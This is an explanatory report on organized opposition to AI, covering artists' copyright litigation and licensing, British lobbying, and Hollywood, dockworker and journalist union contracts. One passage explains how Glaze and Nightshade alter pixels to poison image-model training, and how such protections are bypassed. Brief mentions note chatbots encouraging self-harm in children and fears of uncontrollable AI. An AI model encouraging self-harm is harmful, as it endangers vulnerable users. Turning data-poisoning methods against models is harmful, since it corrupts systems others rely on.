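# Anti-AI Social Movements: How They Develop and How They Affect AI Development

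## What is an anti-AI movement, and what paths can a movement take?

Anti-AI movements are organized efforts to stop or slow artificial intelligence, or to set terms for how companies build and use it. Their demands include bans, pauses, payments and rules. Most of these movements grew up in the 2020s, after chatbots and image generators reached a mass public. Their members include illustrators, screenwriters, trade unionists, clergy, parents, people who live beside proposed data centers (the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers on which AI runs), and researchers who fear that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone. These people often have little else in common, and some use AI at work. Few would describe themselves as members of one movement, so "anti-AI movement" is shorthand for all organized opposition of this kind.

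A social movement is many people and groups acting together over time, partly outside official channels, to bring about or stop a change, though sociologists define its limits differently. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, used the political scientist Sidney Tarrow's definition of a movement as a sustained challenge to powerholders in the name of a disadvantaged population. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, look for organizations that mobilize ordinary citizens for sustained political action to change society through the state. They count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches, but exclude business lobbies such as the Chamber of Commerce, which already have full standing in politics. By their definition, a parents' group that sues a chatbot company is part of a movement, but an AI company's chief executive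 who asks Congress to slow development is not, even if both want the same law. Strikes don't fit this definition well because strikers press an employer rather than the state, but a definition without strikes would miss much of what has happened on AI.

### Six groups and their demands

Individual organizations depart from the usual position of their group, sometimes a long way.

| Group | Grievance | Demand | Usual tactic |
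|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and writers | AI companies train on their work without asking, then sell output that competes with it | Consent, payment, limits on AI scripts and digital replicas | Lawsuits; strikes where there is a union |
| Unions | Employers use AI to cut jobs, hold down pay or watch staff | Notice, bargaining rights, a human in charge of certain decisions | Contract talks, strikes, lobbying |
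| Religious critics | AI can erode human dignity, relationships and responsibility, above all in war | Human control over grave decisions; limits on autonomous weapons | Teaching documents, sermons, appeals to governments |
| Data center opponents | Higher power bills, water use, noise, loss of land | Refusal of a project, or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on building | Zoning hearings, local votes, lawsuits |
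| Pause groups | Nobody can yet show that systems smarter than people would stay under control | A halt to training more powerful general systems, usually until developers can show they are safe | Open letters, lobbying, street protest |
| Parents' groups | Chatbots can foster dependence or encourage self-harm in children | Age limits, safety duties, legal liability | Lawsuits, testimony to legislators |

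The demands do not form a single program, because meeting one can leave the others unmet. A licensing deal that pays novelists for training data would satisfy many writers but would not give pause groups the slowdown in training they want. A resident who keeps a data center out of one county may not mind if it is built in the next. A union that bargains over how a hospital introduces AI has accepted that the hospital will introduce it. A chatbot that reliably kept children out would satisfy many parents but meet none of the other demands in the table.

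The groups share a set of opponents, a handful of very large companies, and this sometimes brings them together. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that land-use disputes have become a proxy for wider worry about AI, since data centers are the one part of the technology that people can physically confront. Several of the groups, such as unions and churches, existed long before they took up AI and will keep their members, money and habits if the issue fades, whereas a pause group has no other cause.

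### Why public opinion is not yet a movement

Americans are wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Because question wording can shift such figures considerably, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited respondents at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, by 55% to 34% when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and by 52% to 9% when Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose. In another Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though "somewhat concerned" is a low threshold. *Global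 Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) covers 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see benefits, while those in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup figures in which good feelings about AI outnumbered bad ones in 34 of 37 countries. People still worry about jobs, as a 37-country Pew survey shows in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

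Answering a survey takes little effort, and many more people support restrictions on AI in surveys than protest for them. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause in its development until safety is proven. The group has an interest in that result, but even half that share would be tens of millions of people. An Associated Press photograph published with *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows supporters of restrictions outside New York City Hall on October 5, 2026, when the City Council held a hearing on AI safety. The caption describes "a small group of people." One photograph is not a head count, and other protests have drawn more people, but the difference in scale is clear.

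Some of the gap exists because people can dislike where a technology is going and still find it useful. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was moving too quickly, but also that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, with roughly one adult in four using a chatbot daily. People also worry about different things. Ortutay and Sanders talked to a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. That driver and someone who fears extinction might both tell a pollster "too fast" but want quite different laws. There is also no obvious political party to take up the complaint. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

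Amenta and colleagues exclude public opinion from their definition of a movement and treat it as a separate factor that may influence politics directly. Legislators may act on polls even when nobody is protesting. A movement adds organization, a demand that legislators can grant or refuse, and people who will still be involved next year.

### How a movement forms

Most grievances never become movements. *Movement Emergence and Success*, an essay for a group that hoped to stir up grassroots action on vaccine hesitancy, warns that sustained movements are "exceedingly rare events." In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence published *Where is the AI safety movement?* by Social Change Lab, an organization that studies protest. The article lists five ingredients of a movement (grievances, trigger events, leaders and narratives, resources, and political opportunities) and concludes that there were sparks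 of resistance to AI but no movement. The sparks included the 2023 Hollywood strikes and the protests by Google employees that led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI with drones.

A movement needs grievances that people share and feel as an injustice. In 2025, Social Change Lab thought that the public was more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that people's grievances were fragmented. The 2026 polls cast doubt on the first claim, at least for the United States, but the second still looks right.

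A trigger event suddenly makes many people see an existing issue as urgent. The Chernobyl reactor disaster did this for the campaign against nuclear power, and the murder of George Floyd did it for Black Lives Matter. Such events mostly amplify movements that already exist, so the response to a disaster depends on who has organized beforehand. For AI, Social Change Lab imagined that the trigger could be a failure of an autonomous weapon, a catastrophic decision in health care, sudden mass unemployment or a huge data breach.

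Leaders and narratives join scattered complaints into a single story, as Martin Luther King Jr. did for civil rights and Greta Thunberg did for the climate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, warned about the end of humanity, but the news moved on to other subjects. Judging from the table, one difficulty is that a person who speaks persuasively for illustrators has no particular claim to speak for farmers beside a substation.

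A movement's resources are its money, networks and press attention, and the two sides differ widely in funding. According to Brookings, the political fund Leading the Future started with $140 million to back pro-AI candidates, while the Guardrails Alliance, which AI company employees set up to argue for oversight, collects small donations.

Scholars have argued for decades about the last ingredient, political opportunity, which is how open a political system is to a movement at a given time. It depends on whether the movement has allies in office, whether there are points where someone can block a decision, and whether elites are divided. Giugni illustrates it with East Germany in 1989. In January, a demonstration in Leipzig drew 150 to 200 people. From mid-October, the Monday marches there drew between 110,000 and 450,000. The grievances had hardly changed in those nine months, but Mikhail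 Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow and cracks in the alliance of Communist states had changed the system around the marchers. Giugni doubts that the protests would have grown so large or achieved so much without those changes.

American AI politics in late 2026 has openings of this kind. Elites are divided. Ortutay and Sanders describe leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one for fear of losing ground to China. Local governments provide the blocking points because data centers, unlike models, need land and permits. This partly explains why opponents have stopped data centers more often than software.

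Once a movement has taken off, it is easy to find an "opportunity" behind it. The sociologist Goldstone (2004) asked how the spread of democratic institutions affects protest, rather than starting from a checklist of factors that make up opportunity. The five ingredients call for the same caution. Social Change Lab illustrates them with movements that grew, and without comparing these to movements that had the same ingredients but failed to grow, nobody can say how well the list predicts success. It is useful for describing what a campaign lacks.

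### Where movements go

The conditions that help a movement grow may not help it win. Amenta and colleagues report that researchers first assumed they would, but have since found that these conditions often cause trouble once the attention-getting phase is over. For example, a shocking event can draw a crowd of people who agree only that it was shocking. A movement can take several paths from there.

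Moderation is a shift toward narrower demands and accepted channels such as bargaining, lobbying and elections. A pause group that stopped asking for a halt and began negotiating over safety tests would be moderating. Radicalization is a shift toward more sweeping demands or more confrontational tactics, up to violence. Demands and tactics can change separately. One group may seek a worldwide ban only by writing to legislators, while members of another chain themselves to a gate over the noise of one cooling system. Capture happens when outside interests, such as a party, an industry or a funder, gain enough control of a movement to use it for their own ends. In decline, a movement loses members, money and press attention without having achieved much. Some movements also end because they succeed. A residents' group that has stopped a data center may have no reason to meet again.

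Different parts of a movement often take different paths at the same time, and each affects the others. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most radical members bring to its moderates.

Success itself needs taking apart. The sociologist William Gamson did so in a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, which Giugni still considered, more than two decades later, perhaps the most systematic work on the subject. Gamson asked two questions of each group. Did its opponents come to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent? And did those people gain new advantages, the actual benefits the group was after? Some groups got both and some got neither. A group that wins acceptance alone has a seat on the committee and nothing to show its members, and Gamson called this co-optation. The opposite case, benefits without recognition,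 Gamson called preemption. (In AI politics that word now usually means something else, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.)

The Brent Spar affair comes close to the second kind. In the summer of 1995 Shell announced plans to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and the environmental group Greenpeace called for a boycott. German drivers in particular avoided Shell's filling stations, and within weeks the company dropped the plan. The campaign won its demand without Shell first accepting Greenpeace as a party to the decision. Giugni adds that even here a third party, perhaps a politician, might have swayed Shell. Such wins can be fragile. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied American welfare policy, argued that governments usually withdraw concessions made during turmoil once it subsides, and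 a group with no recognized role in decisions is badly placed to object.

Gamson also found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Two teams that reanalyzed the data found that groups did better if they did not seek to displace their opponents. If that holds for AI, writers who want to be paid should have an easier time than campaigners who want the leading companies to stop their main work. But another reanalysis, by Goldstone in 1980, cast serious doubt on Gamson's results and gave more weight to political circumstances. Gamson's 53 groups also all date from before 1946.

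Later scholars mostly stopped judging movements by "success". Amenta and colleagues point out that a group can miss enormous goals and still win a great deal for its people, while a group that meets a tiny goal has changed very little. A group can also do worse than fail if it provokes repression. Amenta and colleagues prefer to split lawmaking into stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping the bill, passing it, and carrying it out. Protest has the most influence at the first stage. Anti-AI groups have done well at getting their issue onto the agenda, but it is harder to tell how much they have affected bills, votes and enforcement.

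It can be hard to tell whether a movement caused a gain. If a developer cancels a data center after months of angry hearings, the neighbors have what they wanted, but the developer may have cancelled because of the hearings or because the utility could not supply the power.

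## What have artists and writers fought for, and what have they won?

Artists were among the first to organize against generative AI, which produces new text, pictures or music. In December 2022, a few months after image generators reached the public, illustrators filled the portfolio site ArtStation with a crossed-out "AI" sign. Three artists filed a lawsuit the next month.

To train a model, a company copies enormous numbers of works, many from the open web. LAION-5B, the dataset behind early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, links to more than five billion captioned pictures. The company usually doesn't ask permission from the people who made the works, or pay them. During training, the model learns patterns in the copies, including what distinguishes one illustrator's dragons from another's. The company then sells access to the model, and some of its customers would otherwise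 have hired an illustrator. By September 2022, users of image generators had included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, in their prompts tens of thousands of times to get pictures in his style.

Copyright doesn't help Rutkowski much against imitation of his style, because it protects particular works and not styles. Artists can sue over the copies that companies make for training, and over outputs that closely reproduce a work. But they mostly complain about competition, and in much of the litigation they try to connect that harm to the copying. Many campaigners ask for "consent, credit and compensation." Those who care most about consent may want to refuse even a price that those who care most about compensation would accept.

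### What the courts have decided

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World maps American copyright suits against AI companies. Its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) showed 65 suits in early December 2025, and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 by August 29, 2026. The plaintiffs include cartoonists and novelists as well as Disney, the big record labels and The New York Times.

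Most of these cases depend on fair use, the American rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, meaning one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify. Tech companies say that training transforms works into something new, while copyright owners say that it produces competitors to the originals.

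The largest payout so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed in 2024 against the maker of the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, comparing the model to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their text for users. Anthropic had also bought paper books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup found was fair use too. But the company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

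The piracy claim then headed for trial. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is willful, so Anthropic faced about $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 eligible books. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, lists the week of November 23 for the first payments, about 70% of each award.

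An author who splits the award evenly with a publisher will get less than $1,500 after fees. Books qualified only if someone had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, which left out many foreign and self-published writers. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude. If Alsup's ruling was right, other companies can comply cheaply by buying one secondhand copy of each novel, scanning it and training on it, and the novelist gets nothing from the sale.

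Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district disagreed with Alsup in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books and so weaken the incentive to write them. Alsup had dismissed this fear of competition as no better than a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria answered that teaching children doesn't let one person generate countless rival works. The plaintiffs, however, had barely argued the point or offered evidence for it. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarizes the holding in slides as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering."

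This theory, known as market dilution, is the artists' best hope in American courts because it makes the competition they complain of legally relevant. The law professor Sag (2026) argues against it in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. Copyright is an individual right, and he thinks it fits badly with a speculative harm to writers as a group. Although a novelist can object to copies of a novel, none has ever been able to object to the existence of more novels. Chhabria would reply that the new novels exist because someone copied the old ones.

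The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from the legal database Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for a panel of the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. But its tool only returned passages from existing court opinions, and the judges noted that it was not generative. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should still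 worry generative AI companies facing lawsuits. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the nonprofit Authors Alliance, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

The next big decision is likely to come from New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the filings that OpenAI publicized. The US government backs fair use, as do a composer, a comedy writer and the author Kevin Kelly. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither party. The foundation thinks that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. The court could agree, which would help news publishers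 more than novelists.

Music publishers suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs have received mixed signals from the court. At one hearing, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery," according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The illustrators who sued first, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, are still waiting for a ruling on fair use. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026), *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

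European courts disagree as well. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected a lawsuit by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that a model that stores no pictures is not itself an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that this infringed copyright.

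### How British artists stopped a change in the law

Artists did better with politicians in Britain than in the United States. In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let AI companies copy works for commercial training unless the owner had opted out. Ministers argued that unclear law was driving developers abroad. Artists objected that an opt-out puts the burden of protecting a work on its owner, and that a photographer cannot opt out on behalf of every website that has reposted a picture.

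In February 2025 more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios, with track titles that spelled out a message against legalizing "music theft." British national newspapers printed a shared protest cover, and Elton John and Paul McCartney spoke out. The more important fight was in Parliament, where Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amending a data bill to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on. The Lords repeatedly passed versions of this requirement, and the Commons kept removing them. Kidron lost in the end, but the final act of June 2025 required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

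By then, the government's own consultation had drawn little support for its plan. In its online survey, 88% of respondents wanted companies to need a license in every case, and 3% backed the plan. Because respondents chose to take part and creators' groups had urged their members to do so, the figures measure mobilization better than public opinion. In March 2026, when the report was due, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

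Ministers did not replace it with another plan for training. They kept the existing law, which requires permission for commercial copying in the UK, and said they would gather more evidence before changing it. They also turned to narrower matters such as digital replicas, meaning AI copies of a person's voice or face. The campaign had famous supporters and a House of Lords willing to defy the government, and it was defending an existing law, which is easier than passing a new one. It kept that law from being weakened but won no payments, and as the Getty case showed, British law does little about models trained abroad.

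American artists have won some state laws, such as Tennessee's 2024 act protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. But the federal Justice Department has sided with AI developers on copyright, arguing that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

### Poisoned pictures and "AI slop"

For artists who didn't want to wait for court rulings, a University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao released Glaze in 2023, a free program that makes it harder for AI models to imitate an artist's style. Glaze makes a copy of a picture in a different style, such as a charcoal drawing restyled as a Van Gogh. It then makes tiny changes to the original's pixels, which people barely notice, until the software that image generators use to process pictures represents the original much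 like the Van Gogh version. A model fine-tuned on those files to imitate the artist learns the wrong style. In the team's tests, which included judgments by artists, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried countermeasures.

In January 2024 the same team released Nightshade, which is meant to damage models trained on the images it alters. It can change a picture of a dog so that a model in training registers it as a cat, though people still see a dog. With fewer than 100 such pictures in the training data, the team could corrupt what the image generator SDXL produced for a given prompt.

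Neither Glaze nor Nightshade is a lasting defense. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues in Zurich and at Google DeepMind showed that ordinary methods, such as enlarging a picture with off-the-shelf software, could get around Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another group built LightShed, which detects Nightshade's changes and removes them. Artists can't update the protection on a picture once someone has saved a copy, and pictures that companies copied before 2023 have no protection. Zhao's team has never claimed that the tools are permanent. It says Nightshade is meant to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would rather pay for licenses.

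Boycotts have had smaller effects. In June 2024, after Meta's plans to train on public Instagram posts became widely known, Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI pictures, gained several hundred thousand users in about a week, but Instagram carried on. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement in December 2025 after viewers mocked it. Viewers had also mocked Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement in 2024, but the company made another with AI the next year.

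The critics' most successful creation may be the word "slop," now the usual insult for cheap, mass-produced AI content, which entered the Cambridge Dictionary in its new sense in June 2025. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how scattered online mockery turned into organized campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control. Some platforms have reacted. Li and Banks (2026) note in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI tracks, Pinterest added filters and YouTube's chief executive made managing slop a priority for 2026. Facebook, by contrast, treats slop the same as content made by people.

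Li and Banks also studied what users of six Reddit forums meant by "slop," in 516 posts and comments. Users complained mostly about the content (melted faces, plots that make no sense, cruelty to cartoon animals) and the algorithms that push it. Some enjoyed it, and some defended good AI content against the label. The sample includes only posts that used the phrase "AI slop," so it is weak evidence about people who never complain. But it suggests that the campaign against slop offers artists weak support, because its supporters object to bad pictures. An illustrator whose style a model copies perfectly has a stronger grievance than one whose style it botches, and as the models improve there will be fewer bad pictures to object to.

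### Who gets the licensing money

While the lawsuits went on, companies on both sides began signing contracts. The money goes to the rights holder, who often isn't the person who made the work.

| Deal | Terms | Individual creators |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, books (2024) | $5,000 per title for three years | Authors may refuse; those who accept get half |
| Microsoft and Informa, owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis (2024) | An initial fee of about $10 million | No chance to opt out; royalties as existing contracts provide |
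| OpenAI and News Corp, newspapers (2024) | Reportedly over $250 million in five years | No announced share for reporters |
| Udio and Universal, music (2025) | Undisclosed settlement, then a licensed service | Artists choose whether to take part |
| Suno and Warner, music (2025) | Undisclosed settlement, then licensed models | Artists control use of their names, voices and likenesses |
| OpenAI and Disney, video (2025) | Over 200 characters for the video app Sora; Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | Actors' faces and voices excluded; no announced share for animators |

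HarperCollins offered writers the clearest benefit, since they could choose whether to take part and would receive $2,500 if they did. The Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, welcomed the choice but thought half was far too much for the publisher to keep. The music deals give performers a say over their voices, but how much money reaches them depends on their contracts with the labels. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, warned after the Udio deal that artists tend to end up with scraps from such partnerships. Neither Disney nor OpenAI announced any benefit for animators from their deal, and Sora has since closed.

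Freelance illustrators, who started the protests, have the least to gain from licensing because no label or publisher bargains for them. If a company paid one cent for each picture in a collection of five billion, it would owe $50 million, and an illustrator with 500 pictures in it would get five dollars. Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Artists could reply that a company that can't license all the work it uses should use less of it. A market for training data is likely to pay the owners of big catalogs and give individual artists little.

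### Did licensing turn "stop" into "pay us"?

Some critics say the deals bought off a movement that had wanted to halt the technology. The record labels fit this story best. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024, seeking up to $150,000 per song and a court order to stop the copying. By August 2026, two of the three had settled with Udio and one with Suno, and the services they had accused of mass theft were becoming their business partners. But the labels are large companies with full standing in politics, so they were never part of the movement as Amenta and colleagues define it.

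Most organized writers and artists had asked for payment from the start. In a July 2023 letter, before any of the deals in the table, the Authors Guild told AI companies to get permission and compensate writers. In October 2024, more than 10,000 creators signed a statement condemning the "unlicensed" use of creative work for training, which implies that licensed use could be acceptable. Hollywood's writers and actors, who went on strike in 2023, also settled for terms on AI rather than a ban. For these groups, licensing looks more like a partial win than a change in position. Lawsuits also push toward payment, since class actions usually end in money.

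Other artists did want to stop the use of AI in creative work, and still do. In 2023 the illustrator Molly Crabapple led a letter urging newsrooms not to use AI illustration at all, and called image generators the greatest art heist in history. In 2025 dozens of authors asked publishers to promise never to release books written by machines. Daniel Kibblesmith, a children's author, publicly turned down the HarperCollins offer. These people object to the replacement of human work, which payment doesn't resolve. Other writers and musicians, such as those who filed briefs for OpenAI, think that training needs no permission.

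The 91% claim rate in the Anthropic settlement does not show which view is more common. Publishers filed some of the claims, and an author who refused the money could only have sued alone or received nothing. An author could also take $1,500 for a book that a company had already pirated and still wish the company had never built the model.

Plaintiffs can also use the deals in their lawsuits. Under the fourth fair use factor, they can argue that unlicensed training destroys a market for licenses, and each new contract is evidence that this market exists. Sag answers that many licenses only buy access to data or an end to litigation, so they don't prove a wider market. If the New York judge agrees and finds that training is fair use, AI companies will have much less reason to renew the deals, and the artists who settled for payment could lose that too.

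## What have unions won on AI?

Screenwriters and actors have unions that can stop production, while most of the illustrators and novelists suing AI companies do not. A union can affect how an employer uses a technology without opposing the technology, by bargaining over whether workers must consent to a use, what they earn from it, how much notice they get, how many people stay on the job, and whether a person checks what the machine produces. If the employer breaks the agreement, the union can usually take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept.

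Unions get their leverage mostly by threatening to strike when a contract runs out. American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. That duty clearly covers the effects of a new technology, such as layoffs, but less clearly the decision to buy it. A union often gets a say in that decision only if refusing would cost the employer money.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

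Early in 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or be trained on its members' work. The studios, which bargain together as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, offered an annual meeting about technology instead. The writers went on strike on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them in July and struck for 118 days. Streaming pay mattered at least as much as AI in both disputes.

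The writers' terms allow the use of AI but protect writers' pay and credit. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that text produced by AI does not count as "literary material," the contract's term for a writer's work. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must therefore pay for a first draft, not the lower fee for a rewrite. It must also tell the writer that the material came from AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. The terms don't stop a studio from generating a script, though this saves little money if a union writer then works on it. The two sides never settled whether AI may be trained on writers' work. The union only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it.

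Actors worried about digital replicas of their faces and voices. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan background actors for half a day's pay and then reuse the scans for any purpose. The studios disputed this, saying they would have used a scan only in the production that hired the actor. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that under the final contract, a producer must normally give 48 hours' notice before a scan and get new consent each time it reuses the replica in another project. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, a background actor called in only for a scan earns a full day's pay, and if the replica then plays a principal character, the actor earns a principal's rate for the days the part would have taken.

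The deal's weak point is that an actor who refuses a scan can lose the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer may refuse to hire them for this reason, though the union points out that producers already did this less openly. A star can refuse and keep the part, but an extra will probably lose the day's work. About 78% of the actors who voted approved the deal, a modest margin after a long strike, and some of its opponents thought the AI terms were too weak.

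### What the 2026 contracts changed

Both unions reached new deals in spring 2026 without a strike. The writers' contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one duty. A company that licenses scripts for AI training must notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the license (WGA, 2026). The duty applies only when an unaffiliated firm pays for the license and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public, so a studio that trains its own model on its own archive does not have to notify the union under this clause. The clause gives the union no veto over the license and no guaranteed share of the money.

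The writers had other priorities. Their health fund was running short, and the WGA (2026) expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years. Screen Daily reported that members approved the contract with 90% of the vote, but only 4,738 voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023.

The actors got more on AI. The changes below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and SAG-AFTRA's guide to the earlier terms.

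| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Using a replica to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had consented beforehand | Barred wherever the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Using a replica that the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reruns and streaming) |
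| Using a fully artificial performer | Notice to the union, then bargaining | The same, with a fixed timetable, a test of "significant additional value," and possible damages |
| Licensing performances to train commercial AI | No specific duty to tell the union | Written notice, and a meeting if the union asks |

The strike rule protects the union's ability to bargain. A strike works because the studio can't make the film without the actors. If the studio can finish the film with their replicas, the union loses the threat it used to win the rules on replicas.

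The union and the studios argued hardest over artificial performers, which the contract calls "synthetics." The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a London company promoted in 2025. The union was expected to ask for a fee equal to a human actor's pay whenever a production used a synthetic, which people in the industry called the "Tilly Tax." According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider the fee because they had no use of synthetics to negotiate over. They agreed instead not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to show this by comparing the synthetic with both a real actor and a replica of that actor.

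The contract does not define that phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the vagueness deters studios because an arbitrator could award more than an actor would have earned. He also argues that a month of bargaining would disrupt a shooting schedule. His argument is plausible while synthetics are a novelty. But a studio that expected to save millions with them might accept the delay, and the first arbitrator to interpret the phrase in a studio's favor would remove much of the deterrent. Both contracts run until 2030, and AI could change a great deal by then. The unions have tried to allow for that by including duties to notify and bargain, which apply even to tools that don't exist yet.

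### Dockworkers, hotel staff and journalists

The toughest terms outside entertainment cover port machinery, much of which involves little AI. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, but left automation for later talks. In December, President-elect Trump sided with the union, saying the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bans equipment that runs without human involvement. Ports may bring in semi-automated cranes, but they have to add workers when they do.

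Employers say that such cranes stack more containers on the same land, and that the busier port would then employ more people. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that automation had had mixed effects on performance and jobs at the ports that used it. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers instead let employers mechanize in return for a fund, eventually worth $29 million, that paid for earlier retirement and guaranteed earnings. That deal gave existing workers a share of the gains but did little for people who might have been hired later.

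Hotel workers in Las Vegas reached a deal more like the West Coast's. In November 2023, days before a strike deadline, the Culinary Workers Union settled with the largest casino companies. The contracts require the companies to give notice before introducing new technology and to offer training. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service.

The union contract at the news site Politico requires 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect journalists' work, and human oversight when the company uses AI to gather news. But Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and later launched a tool that generated policy reports for subscribers. The union took the company to arbitration and won in late 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

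### Other countries

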